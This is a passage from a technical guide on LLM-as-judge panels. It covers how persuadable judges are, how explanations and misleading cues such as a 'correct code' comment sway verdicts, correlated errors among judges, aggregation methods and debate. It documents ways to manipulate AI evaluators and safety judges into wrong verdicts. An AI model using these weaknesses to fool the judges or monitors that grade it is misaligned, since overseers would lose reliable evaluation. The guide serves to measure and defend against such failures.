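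1 − (0.5 × 0.194 + 0.5 × 0) = 0.903

In the first test, where every challenge opposed the judge, each reversal also counts as movement towards the named response, so PS and DS are both 0.49 and the score is 0.51. The formula therefore gives the same two models 0.51 or 0.903, depending on how the tester chose the sides. Someone who saw only the 0.903 could not tell that these judges reversed about half of their verdicts in the first test.

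A score of 0.903 also sounds better than it is, because a counterbalanced test with equal weights can't produce a score below 0.5. The table shows this for four invented judges, assuming that half the challenges oppose the first verdict and neutral requests change nothing. The last row gives approximate values for the real judges.

| Judge | Reversals when the challenge opposes the verdict | Reversals when it supports the verdict | PS | DS | ERS |
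|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes a verdict | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Gives way to 49% of opposing challenges | 49% | 0% | 0.245 | 0.245 | 0.755 |
| Always sides with the challenge | 100% | 0% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reverses every verdict after any challenge | 100% | 100% | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, counterbalanced test | about 18% | about 21% | 0.194 | 0 | 0.903 |

The third judge scores 0.5 even though it is useless, since anyone can get any verdict from it. The second changes its verdict after nearly half of all objections and scores 0.755, which many people would consider decent. The judge with the perfect score may ignore evidence.

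Reporting the first two columns is better than reporting the last one. The reversal rate under opposing challenges matters most for a panel, because most objections to a verdict come from those who disagree with it.

### A shifted threshold or a lost ability to tell right from wrong

An explanation attached to an answer can sway a judge, as the "correct code" comment can. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 14 judges that take images as well as text. Each judge saw an image, a question and an answer, and decided whether the answer was right. The main set had 180 answers, 96 wrong and 84 correct. The researchers kept the answers the same and varied the attached explanations.

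| Explanation attached to the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Ordinary justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |
| Generic filler that supports no answer | 45.5% | 25.1% |
| Reasoning borrowed from another item | 74.5% | 54.0% |

Plausible explanations lowered the rate at which judges rejected wrong answers by 12.5 to 13.8 points. Persuasive arguments, which another model wrote using 41 techniques, lowered it no more than an ordinary justification did, so an operator can't rely on spotting manipulative language. The filler serves the same purpose as the neutral request in the four-step test. It made judges slightly stricter, which suggests that the content of the plausible explanations caused the drop, rather than the presence of extra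 text.

The judges also rejected fewer correct answers, so their overall accuracy fell only from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%. Someone monitoring accuracy alone would have missed most of the change.

These figures could mean that the judges had become more likely to accept any answer, or that they had become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Cai and colleagues separate the two with signal detection theory, which treats a judge as giving each answer an internal score for how wrong it seems and rejecting answers that score above a threshold. If the threshold rises, the judge rejects fewer answers of both kinds. If the judge gets worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, their scores become more similar and the two rejection rates move closer together.

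Let W be the share of wrong answers that a judge rejects and C the share of correct answers that it rejects. The function z turns a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) = 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The two measures are

discriminability: d′ = z(W) − z(C)

criterion: c = ½ × [z(W) + z(C)]

A higher d′ means better discrimination. A lower c means that the judge accepts more readily.

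Without explanations, the open model Qwen3-VL-8B rejected 40.6% of the wrong answers and 20.7% of the correct ones. These rates correspond to z values of −0.24 and −0.82, so d′ is 0.58 and c is −0.53. With ordinary justifications, the rates fell to 17.7% and 4.8%, which gives a d′ of 0.74 and a c of −1.30. The judge was much more lenient with justifications, but no worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

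The average judge followed the same pattern. Its criterion fell by 0.39 to 0.45 under the three kinds of plausible explanation, while its discriminability rose by 0.04 to 0.09, too little to distinguish from no change. This is somewhat encouraging, because an operator can try to correct a shifted threshold by asking for stricter grading, but no threshold helps a judge that can't tell the answers apart. The correction is unreliable, however: instructing judges to be conservative raised Gemma 3-12B's rejection of wrong answers by 22.7 points but lowered InternVL3.5-8B's by 1 point. Withholding the explanation is simpler when the panel only has to grade the final answer.

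Persuadability varied with the judges' age and size. The eight open models, from the Gemma 3, InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL families, date from 2025 and have at most 32 billion parameters. When explanations were present, their rejection rate for wrong answers fell by about 20 points on average. Among the six newer proprietary judges, the rate fell by between 4 and 13 points for four and rose for the other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna.

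Those two improved for different reasons. Gemini 3.1 Pro became a little stricter with any added text, including the filler, so the content of the explanations seems to have made little difference to it. GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers and fewer correct ones, so it became better at telling them apart. But it was misled like the others on a second set of images, so a judge that does well on one kind of item may not do well on every kind. Cai and colleagues set every judge to its lowest level of reasoning, and an operator who allows more may get different results.

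The rejection rates in the table are also more informative than a flip rate alone. Cai and colleagues compare a judge that rejects 80 wrong answers and then accepts 40 of them with one that rejects 4 and then accepts 2. Both have a flip rate of 50%, but the first lets through twenty times as many additional errors.

### Judges that look firm because they are guessing

Some questions have no agreed answer, so a tester can't count right and wrong verdicts. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* instead measures whether a side's chance of winning depends on which model argues for it. It uses 15 legal cases that had divided the appeal judges who heard them. Four models wrote arguments for both sides of each case. Twenty judge set-ups, some of them the same model with different amounts of reasoning, then read one argument for each side and decided.

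Since each advocate argues either side at random, a judge that ignored the quality of the arguments would let each advocate win about half of the time. Pairwise persuadability is the distance from that even split:

p₂ = |m₁ − m₂| / (2n)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of trials that each of two advocates won against the other, and n is the total number of trials. If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials, p₂ is (75 − 25)/200 = 0.25. The maximum is 0.5, when one advocate wins every trial. For the most unequal pair of advocates, p₂ ranged from 0.13 to 0.41 across the judges, so the better advocate won between 63% and 91% of trials.

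An independent judge should have a low value, but a judge that picks at random also scores about 0, as does one that always picks the party it reads about first, if the order is random. A low value therefore doesn't show that a judge can recognise the better argument, which it must do to prefer it.

This problem affected the judge with the lowest average persuadability across all pairs of advocates, GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning. When the researchers reversed the order of the parties and their arguments, 58% of its verdicts changed, compared with about 50% expected from coin tosses. When it read only an argument against its earlier verdict, it switched in 77% to 82% of trials. Gemini 3.1 Pro really was hard to persuade. It changed only 11% of its verdicts when the order was reversed and 7% to 11% in the one-sided test. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.1, which was also hard to persuade, are no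 longer leading models, but both are far newer than GPT-4o.

An operator who measures pairwise persuadability should therefore always run the order reversal and the one-sided test as well. On items with known answers, an accuracy check serves the same purpose, because a judge that guesses will fail it.

### The same argument in a conversation and side by side

How an argument is presented to a judge can matter as much as its content. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) had eight models answer multiple-choice questions, then showed each one another model's reasoning for a different answer. In one condition, this reasoning came as a follow-up message in the same conversation. In the other, the model saw both answers side by side and chose the more accurate one. When a model's first answer was wrong, the rival answer was always correct. The models, all now old, were DeepSeek-V3,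 GPT-4o-mini, three versions of GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3 and two versions of Llama 4.

| How the model received the rival answer | Wrong first answers corrected | Correct first answers abandoned | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up message with full reasoning | 66.4% | 45.2% | about 21 points |
| Side by side | 55.7% | 31.1% | 24.6 points |

Side-by-side comparison lost some valid corrections but prevented a larger number of harmful changes. Llama 3.3 abandoned 80% of its correct answers in conversation and 43% in side-by-side comparison. Only GPT-4o-mini adopted the rival answer more often side by side than in conversation.

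The most persuasive of the other follow-up formats corrected 92.9% of the models' wrong answers but also made them abandon 75.7% of their correct ones. The difference between these two rates, about 17 points, was among the worst. In a test that included only wrong answers, this format would look excellent.

The legal study found a similar effect in some newer models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 11% of its decisions when it read a one-sided argument in a fresh prompt, but 55% when the same argument followed its own earlier decision in a conversation. GPT-5.1 changed slightly more of its decisions with the fresh prompt. An operator who wants a judge to consider an objection should test both formats. For many judges, a fresh prompt that contains both positions will be safer.

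### Scoring both directions

Kim and Khashabi call the difference in the last column the correction rate. It is positive for every format that they tried, which could suggest that challenging a judge is generally worthwhile. But about half of the first answers in their sample were wrong, by design. The effect on a real judge depends on how often it is right to begin with. If p is the share of first verdicts that are right, G the share of wrong verdicts that a challenge corrects and L the share of right verdicts that it destroys, then challenging every verdict changes accuracy by

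(1 − p) × G − p × L

With the conversational rates in the table, a judge that starts at 50% accuracy gains 10.6 points, while one that starts at 80% loses 0.8 × 45.2 − 0.2 × 66.4 = 22.9 points. The break-even point is about 60%, or 64% when the answers are shown side by side. Any judge worth using on a panel should start above that, and so would lose accuracy. The test is severe because every correct verdict is challenged. In real use, correct verdicts should attract fewer objections than wrong ones, and the operator can put the actual frequencies of objections into the formula.

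The same arithmetic explains why Dutta and Moharir found that 64% of reversals moved the judge away from the human preference. The judges were slightly more likely to reverse a wrong verdict (54%) than a right one (45%), but 68% of their first verdicts were right, so most reversals were still of right verdicts.

More recent judges have the same problem. *Jagged Judges* tested nine of them with repeats, single challenges and ten-turn conversations. They included versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.1, which are newer than GPT-4o but no longer the latest. The judges changed 2% to 9% of their verdicts under changes that added no information, such as repeats. After a single scripted challenge, GPT-5 changed 32% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 7%. Claude 4.6 Opus changed the fewest verdicts when no information was added, at 2%, but changed 44% under sustained pressure, so consistency on repeats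 is a poor guide to persuadability.

When another model adapted its arguments over ten turns, the judges changed an average of 62% to 91% of their verdicts, depending on the task. Where the right answer was known, the changes almost always made the judges less accurate overall. The researchers chose items on which judges were likely to be uncertain, so these rates are probably higher than an operator would see on routine work. They still suggest that a single challenge gives only a lower limit on how many verdicts a determined persuader could change.

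A test set for one judge should therefore include sound objections to the judge's wrong verdicts and unsound objections to its correct ones. Some of the items should be difficult. In the first test by Dutta and Moharir, the flip rate was 43% on pairs where the two judges had initially agreed and 75% where they had disagreed.

A judge's accuracy also depends on which answer carries the misleading cue. When Lukassen and colleagues attached one irrelevant cue to the worse of two answers, the accuracy of the typical typed decision model rose from 66% to 81%, because these models avoid answers that carry it. With the same cue on the better answer, accuracy fell to 41%. A test that attached the cue only to worse answers would have made this weakness look like an improvement in accuracy.

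The test also needs enough items. In the earlier example with judges that are right 80% of the time, a large panel fails once a bad member can change each correct judge's verdict with a probability above 37.5%. If a judge drops 30 of 100 correct verdicts after unsound challenges, the 95% interval for its true rate runs from about 22% to 40%, which includes that limit. If it drops 120 of 400, the interval runs from about 26% to 35%, entirely below the limit.

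## Measuring whether judges make the same mistakes

A judge can be accurate and hard to persuade and still add nothing to a panel, because it may be wrong on exactly the items the other judges get wrong. The operator has to compare the judges' mistakes item by item, using blind votes on items with known answers, because testing each judge separately can't reveal this overlap.

Blind votes rule out copied mistakes, and known answers show whether two matching verdicts are both right or both wrong.

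### The error table

Give each judge a column and each item a row, and enter 0 where the judge was right and 1 where it was wrong. Any two columns then reduce to four counts. Suppose judges A and B each misjudge 20 of 100 functions:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 72 | 8 |
| A wrong | 8 | 12 |

Independent errors would coincide on about 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the functions. These coincide on 12%.

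The phi correlation puts this excess on a standard scale. If a is the number of items that both judges get wrong, d the number that both get right, and b and c the numbers that only one of them gets wrong, then

φ = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

Here φ = (12 × 72 − 8 × 8) / √(20 × 80 × 20 × 80) = 800/1600 = 0.5. Phi is 0 when the judges' errors coincide as often as they would by chance, 1 when the judges fail on exactly the same items, and negative when they tend to fail on different ones.

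Phi measures the correlation between judges' errors, while kappa measures agreement between their verdicts. For the invented pair of judges that both fell for a "correct code" comment on the same ten functions, kappa and phi are both 1. For the pair whose judges each missed two bugs, with none in common, kappa is 0.86 but phi is −0.02. Kappa is high for both pairs, and only phi shows that the judges in the first pair make the same mistakes, so the second judge adds nothing to the first.

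It helps to calculate phi separately for items that should pass and items that should fail. Suppose 20% of the functions are wrong, and two lenient judges each accept a wrong function 40% of the time, independently, and never reject a correct one. Their phi is 0 among the wrong functions but 0.35 over all the functions, only because every error falls on a wrong function.

### The effective number of votes

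The average phi over all pairs of judges gives the effective number of votes, which is the number of independent judges that would carry as much information as the actual panel. For k judges with an average correlation of φ, it is

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The formula comes from survey statistics, where Leslie Kish published it in 1965. Averaging k independent measurements divides their variance by k. If the measurements have an average pairwise correlation of φ, the variance of their average is 1 + (k − 1)φ times larger, so it is only as precise as the average of k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent measurements.

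Kohli measured an average phi of 0.391 among nine judges, which makes them equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. With the same correlation, three judges are equivalent to 1.68 independent votes and five to 1.95. Adding more judges can't raise the number above 1/0.391 = 2.56.

The formula treats all pairs as about equally correlated. Kohli checked this with a second estimate, calculated from the full matrix of pairwise correlations, and got 2.16.

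A high effective number of votes doesn't mean the judges are good. A judge that guesses at random has a phi of about 0 with every other judge, so adding one can raise the effective number of votes without adding any information. For example, eight judges with an average phi of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.14 independent votes, and adding a random judge raises that to 2.62. An operator who picks judges only for low correlation will therefore tend to pick bad ones.

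Kohli recommends caution when n_eff/k is below 0.5, but this ratio falls as the panel grows, even if the judges are equally correlated. At a phi of 0.391, a panel of three passes with a ratio of 0.56 and a panel of nine fails with 0.24. It makes more sense to look at phi itself.

### Nine judges on four datasets

The judges in Kohli's study were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3, all about a year old or older. They voted blind on three sets of 1,000 items. In two of the sets, MNLI and SNLI, the judge reads two statements and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, AlphaNLI, it chooses between two hypotheses. These tasks are narrower than grading, but each item has an unusually large number of human labels, 100, and the majority label counts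 as correct. In a fourth set, RewardBench, the judge picks the better of two model responses, and the answers are fixed.

To find out what nine independent judges would have achieved, Kohli simulated them:

1. Sort the items into three equal groups by how much the human annotators disagreed.
2. For each judge and each group, record how often the judge gives each label when the right label is known.
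3. For every item, draw nine votes from these records, each without regard to the others, and take the majority.
4. Repeat 10,000 times and average the accuracy.

The simulated judges have the same strengths and weaknesses as the real ones, including on harder items, but their remaining errors are independent.

| Dataset | Average phi | Effective votes | Real panel | Best single judge | Simulated independent panel |
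|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The average judge was right on 67.5% of the MNLI items. A majority of three independent judges with that accuracy would be right about 75% of the time. The panel was right on 72.0%, which is between these two figures, roughly as expected for a panel with an effective number of two votes.

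The panel matched the best judge on MNLI and scored below it on the other three sets. Picking the best of nine judges after seeing the answers slightly inflates that judge's score, but not by the 6.5 points that separate it from the panel on SNLI. The best judge also differed between datasets, with Qwen3-32B best on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI, so an operator would have to find it by testing on the kind of item the panel will grade.

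All nine judges were right on 290 of the MNLI items and all nine were wrong on 51. Independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one item. On 29 of the 51, the judges chose the same wrong label, so 29 of the 319 unanimous verdicts were false consensus. Unanimity was still informative, since unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time and divided ones 63.1%. But if the judges had been independent, unanimous verdicts would have been wrong only about 0.02% of the time.

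Using judges from different companies helped very little. Pairs from the same company had an average phi of about 0.44, against 0.39 for other pairs, and the three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest phi, at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families lowered the effective number of votes to 1.93. Rewording the prompt or raising the sampling temperature changed almost nothing, but asking judges to reason step by step raised the average phi to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

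Removing one judge at a time improved the panel's accuracy in six of nine cases. The largest improvement, 1.3 points, came from removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, although this slightly lowered the effective number of votes. Removing Llama 4 Scout lowered the effective number most but reduced accuracy by only 0.1 points. Because accuracy and the effective number of votes can move in opposite directions, an operator needs to measure both.

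Kohli's estimate of the effective number stabilized after 200 to 300 items. That is encouraging, but the number of items needed depends on how often the judges make errors. These judges were wrong about a third of the time, so 200 items gave about 65 errors per judge. A judge that is wrong 5% of the time would need about 1,300 items to produce as many.

### Hard items and doubtful labels

Some items are hard for every judge, so even judges with nothing else in common will fail on them together. Kohli's simulation accounts for this difficulty only to the extent that human disagreement measures it. The three difficulty groups explain 6.8% of the 22-point gap on MNLI, and ten groups explain 13.5%. Across the datasets, 66% to 87% of the gap remains unexplained.

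Kohli also shuffled each judge's errors among items of similar difficulty, which preserves the judge's error rates but removes any link with the other judges' errors beyond shared difficulty. The average phi fell from 0.391 to 0.060, and none of 10,000 shuffles produced an average close to 0.391. The correlation also held within each of the three labels, so the lenient-judge effect doesn't explain it either.

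This rules out difficulty for humans as the main explanation, but not difficulty for language models, which may be different. An item can be obvious to people and still mislead every model. If you measured difficulty by the share of models that fail, most of the gap would probably disappear, because you would be measuring the shared errors themselves.

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, sampled one judge several times and took the majority vote. They then predicted the majority's accuracy with a model in which the votes on any one item are independent, but the chance of a correct vote varies from item to item. This model was typically off by 0.4 to 0.8 percentage points, while a model with the same chance on every item was off by 8 to 9 points. The close fit is weaker evidence than an accurate forecast would be, because they estimated how much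 the chance varied from the same votes. It still shows that "the judges share errors" and "some items are hard for all of these judges" can describe the same votes equally well.

For most purposes the operator can ignore the distinction, because adding another similar judge won't help on those items either way. Sampling the same judge again helps even less. Repeated votes from Qwen3 judges correlated at 0.94 to 0.97 on one dataset, and five votes from the smallest judge raised accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%.

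Doubtful labels are a more serious objection. Where the answer key is wrong, every judge that gets the item right is marked wrong, which alone makes the judges' errors appear correlated. Suppose nine judges choose between two answers, each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. If 10% of the answer key is wrong, their measured average phi would be 0.17, and they would appear to be worth 3.8 independent votes instead of nine.

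Some of the labels in Kohli's data may be wrong, since a third of the items were drawn from those people disagreed on most. Of the 51 items that every judge got wrong, 36 belonged to that third, and on 22 of them fewer than half of the annotators had chosen the "right" label. Some of these are disputes rather than errors. But on 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 independent votes, and they were worth even fewer on RewardBench, which has fixed answers, than on any of the other sets. So bad labels probably explain some of the errors, but not most of the correlation.

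Kohli also drew ten human labels at random for each item and calculated their effective number. These labels had only the item in common, yet the ten were equivalent to only 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes. Against this baseline, which is fairer than nine, the models have about half the independence of a human panel. That is a real deficit, but a smaller one than "nine judges, two votes" suggests.

An operator can avoid most labeling problems by filling the error table from cases whose answers are not in dispute, such as functions that fail a test or items with planted errors.

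### Comparing agreement between judges with agreement with the answers

A quicker check uses only kappa. It compares the agreement between two judges to each judge's agreement with the known answers on the same items.

Judges that make errors independently should agree with one another less than they agree with the correct answers, because the correlation between two such judges' verdicts is the product of their correlations with the answers. For example, two judges that are each right 80% of the time on items with two equally common answers each have a kappa of 0.6 with the answers. If their errors are independent, they give the same verdict 68% of the time, which is a kappa of 0.36, or 0.6 × 0.6. Judges that agree with each other as much as they agree with the answers are therefore making some of the same mistakes, and judges that agree with each other even more are making many of the same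 mistakes.

*The Judge Knows When It Knows* applies this comparison to judges that look at screenshots of two versions of a web page and predict which won a real A/B test. Panels of Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro had a kappa of 0.74 with each other, but only 0.21 and 0.18 with the real results. If their errors had been independent, the kappa between the panels would have been about 0.04. Gemini 3 Flash's answers to two differently worded prompts had a kappa of 0.88. Sixteen votes from one model were equivalent to 1.9 to 2.6 independent votes.

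Repeating the panel didn't expose the problem. When the researchers ran it on held-back tests, its unanimous verdicts matched those of an earlier run on all 31 tests that the two runs had in common. Yet the kappa between the 33 unanimous verdicts and the real results was −0.10. The panel was right on 75.8% of them, while always choosing the new version of the page would have been right on 93.9%. Thirty-three verdicts are too few to show that the panel has no skill, but they are enough to show that it can reach the same unanimous verdict twice and be wrong both times.

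The work comes from a company that sells such predictions, and the result is easier to believe because it makes the product look bad. The task is extreme, because a screenshot may not contain enough information to predict the winner. Fifteen human specialists did no better than chance on 50 of the tests, yet they agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.53, which made them equivalent to 1.8 independent specialists. People and models may have learned the same conventional wisdom about web pages, and agreement within either group mostly measured that.

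Newer judges show the same pattern on more ordinary grading. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with Jev, a typed decision model. On all seven datasets with graded scales, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. On one set of chatbot responses, agreement was 0.66 among the judges and 0.31 with the human labels, measured by a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses.

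They also counted how often the other judges repeated Jev's most confident errors. The others gave the same wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts, or 96.0%. The expected rate was 50.3%, based on how often each judge gave that wrong answer to other items with the same criterion and label, so general harshness or leniency doesn't explain the excess. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated them 94.8% of the time.

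Doubtful labels again explain some of the apparent errors. On the datasets with several raters, 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors were on items where the raters had disagreed. Rao and Callison-Burch also note that a common offset could make judges agree closely with each other but poorly with the labels. On six of the seven datasets, all of these judges scored lower than people did. An offset is the easiest shared error to repair, because the operator can measure it on labelled items and add it back.

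A shared bias may also leave some conclusions unchanged. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three model judges agreed with one another far more than three human annotators did, and were consistent with a shared model pattern rather than with human judgement. But the judges and annotators all ranked the three systems under comparison the same way. A bias that affects every system equally does no harm if the operator only needs a ranking, but it does if each item has to pass or fail.

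### Where models share errors most

Judges may share errors most on the items that somebody has designed to be difficult. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four specialised safety judges on responses from models under attack, with 6,642 human labels. To measure agreement on each response, it uses

S = 1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

and p is the share of judges that call the response harmful. S is 1 when the judges are unanimous and 0 when they split evenly. For several kinds of harmful request, average agreement was close to 1 while the judges were consistently wrong.

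The study also held out one judge at a time and looked at the responses that all the others had misjudged. If the judges' errors were independent, the held-out judge would be as accurate on these responses as on any others. Instead, judges that were right on 51% to 59% of responses overall were right on only 17% to 30% of these.

The researchers' choice of responses exaggerates how often judges make the same mistakes. People labelled only responses that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, and 78% of these were harmless. A response that one safety judge misclassifies is more likely than average to be misclassified by another. The result should concern anyone whose panel sees only items selected by an earlier filter, but it does not estimate how often safety judges fail together on ordinary traffic.

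The largest study of shared errors, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), covers models that answer questions rather than judge answers. It used the results of 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from one leaderboard and 349 models on 12,032 questions from another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard (33% expected by chance) and 42% of the time on the second (13% expected by chance).

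Random choice is a low baseline for shared errors, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. The differences between pairs of models are more informative. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. This is partly expected, because accurate models get the easy questions right, and their remaining errors are on questions with a very plausible wrong answer or a mistake in the answer key. Even so, an operator who replaces weak judges with strong ones should expect fewer errors but more overlap among those that remain.

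Kim and colleagues found that two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. The fact that judges come from different vendors is therefore poor evidence that they make independent mistakes.

A judge can also share errors with the model it is grading. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking other models. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the one that supplied the key, because a wrong answer counted as right whenever it matched a mistake in the key. The error table should therefore include wrong outputs from the models that the panel will grade.

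### What better aggregation can repair

If three of five judges are near-copies, it seems natural to count them as one. Several methods are designed to do something like this, often without using any known correct answers.

The classic method, from Dawid and Skene (1979), starts with provisional answers, usually the majority's, and uses them to estimate how often each judge makes each kind of mistake. It then recalculates the probable answers, giving more weight to the judges that seem reliable, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. This works well for a judge that is erratic on its own, but it assumes that judges err independently once the right answer is fixed. If three judges share a mistake, the method treats their agreement as evidence that all three are reliable and gives them more weight.

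Ising models, which physicists developed to describe magnets, drop the assumption of independence. They include a term for each judge's tendency to accept and a term for each pair of judges, which measures how much more often the two vote together than their separate tendencies would produce. If the pair terms are the same whatever the right answer is, the result is still a weighted vote, but the weights allow for redundancy. If the pair terms depend on the right answer, the pattern of agreement is itself evidence about that answer. Suppose that when the right answer is "accept", judges vote as a block, sometimes for the wrong side, and that when it is "reject", they vote separately and lean mildly towards "reject". A unanimous "reject" is then evidence for "accept". *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* proves that in a case like this, methods that assume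 independence get a fixed share of items wrong however many judges vote, while the best rule's error rate falls to zero as judges are added.

*AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) accounts for differences in judges' reliability and in how they use a rating scale. It estimates both from the ratings alone and gives unreliable judges less weight. It assumes that judges' ratings are independent given an item's quality, so it doesn't correct for shared errors, and Ahn acknowledges that it inherits any bias that all the judges share.

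| Method | Needs known answers | Allows for shared errors | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dawid-Skene, in Kohli | No | No | −1.3 to +0.8 points over majority vote |
| Weights based on accuracy, in Kohli | Yes | No | 0 to +0.2 points over majority vote |
| Weights based on phi, in Kohli | Yes | Yes | −2.5 to +1.4 points over majority vote |
| Ising model with answer-dependent pair terms | No | Yes | +8 to +10 points over majority vote |
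| AGORA | No | No | +0.005 to +0.027 in rank correlation with human scores over the mean |

Kohli compares these gains with the gap between the real panel and the simulated independent one. The first two methods closed at most 11% of that gap. Weights based on phi closed 21% on RewardBench but made the panel worse on AlphaNLI, so they are hard to recommend.

The Ising results look much better. With six judges, accuracy rose from 80% to 90% on judging whether a passage answers a question, from 69% to 79% on spotting toxic comments, and from 60% to 68% on checking summaries. The gains over a weighted majority vote were 7 to 8 points. Aleksandr Podkopaev's Amazon Science post about the same method, *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*, gives improvements of 9% to 14%. These are probably relative, since a rise from 82% to 90% is 8 points but about 10% of the starting value.

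These gains don't contradict Kohli, who didn't test an Ising model. Three of the six judges were also on Kohli's panel, so the tasks and the method probably account for most of the difference. The Ising model also had 1,000 to 3,000 unlabelled items per task to learn from, which a small evaluation won't have. The main results also don't include the best single judge, which beat every aggregation method on three of Kohli's four datasets.

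*From Many Voices to One* describes another method, CARE, which is meant to separate the quality of an answer from things that mislead several judges at once, such as the answer's length. In Ahn's tests, CARE did little better than a plain average on the full datasets and no better on samples of 50 items.

Ahn also tried dropping the judge that agreed least with the others. On sets of 50 items, this achieved most of AGORA's gain on one dataset and slightly exceeded it on another. But when the other judges share errors, the dropped judge may be the only one that is right.

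All of these methods are limited to reinterpreting votes the judges have already cast. Kohli's panel was wrong on 280 MNLI items. On 51 of them, no judge chose the right label, so no weighting could have produced it. On the other 229, at least one judge was right, but recovering the right label requires identifying which judge to trust. Methods that use no known answers must also assume that judges are usually better than chance, because votes alone don't show whether a panel is mostly right or mostly wrong in the same way. Even a small set of known answers can test that assumption.

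### When more votes make the panel worse

Condorcet's theorem also implies that adding independent judges makes a majority vote less accurate when each judge is right less than half the time. If each is right 40% of the time, a majority vote of three is right 35% of the time, and a vote of nine is right 27% of the time.

Judges can be well above chance overall and still below it on some items. Suppose every judge is right 90% of the time on four-fifths of the items and 30% of the time on the rest, and the judges vote independently on each item.

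| Judges | Majority right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 78.0% |
| 3 | 82.1% |
| 5 | 82.6% |
| 9 | 81.9% |
| Very many | 80.0% |

After five judges, each additional pair loses more on the hard items than it gains on the easy ones. The average phi in this example is 0.34, close to what Kohli measured, but the effective number of votes keeps rising as the panel grows. An operator can learn from that number that extra judges add little, but not that they do harm.

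Better models may still score below chance on some items. Suppose an operator tests a new judge, stronger than any on the panel, on 100 pairs of research proposals, and it picks the one experts preferred in fewer than half of them. With so few pairs, a score slightly below half could be luck, and experts can disagree about which proposal is better. But that result wouldn't justify taking a majority vote of several such judges.

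Before adding judges to a panel, an operator should sort the items with known answers by difficulty and check the judges' accuracy on the hardest group. If their accuracy is below chance, those items need a reference solution, a test that runs the code or a human grader.

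## What happens when judges see one another's verdicts

After collecting the blind votes, an operator can stop there or show each judge the others' verdicts, usually with their reasons, and collect an exposed vote. Discussion can correct mistakes that no method of counting blind votes could, because a judge that learns something new can change its verdict, but it can also spread one judge's mistake to the whole panel.

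### The case for discussion

Suppose two of three judges accept the faulty second-largest function, and the third rejects it after trying the list 3, 5 and 5. A majority vote gives the wrong verdict. If the third judge can show the others that list, they can work through the code, see that it returns 5 instead of 3, and change their verdicts for a good reason.

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, offer a proof that discussion beats a majority vote. In their procedure, the judges answer independently, then read the discussion so far and answer again, until they all agree or run out of rounds. If they still disagree, the majority decides. The proof treats each judge as working from some reading of the task, such as "second-largest distinct value" or "second-largest element, counting repeats". It assumes that:

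- the right reading leads to the right verdict more often than any wrong reading does
- the task fits the right reading better than any wrong one
- every judge starts by giving every reading some chance
- once the reading is fixed, the judges' responses are independent of one another
- at least one judge's first response fits the right reading best.

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the fourth assumption can fail if judges copy one another or share strong biases. The fifth probably failed on the 51 items where none of Kohli's nine judges chose the right label.

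Even when all five hold, one strong argument can outweigh two weak ones. Suppose a judge has read the task and is evenly divided between two readings. It then sees two responses that are each twice as likely under the right reading, and one that is ten times as likely under the wrong reading. The proof's update rule multiplies these ratios, so the judge gives the right reading odds of 4 to 10, or a 29% chance, even though two of the three blind votes favoured it. This is sensible if an argument's force reflects the evidence behind it, but persuadable judges respond to forceful arguments even when there is no evidence behind them.

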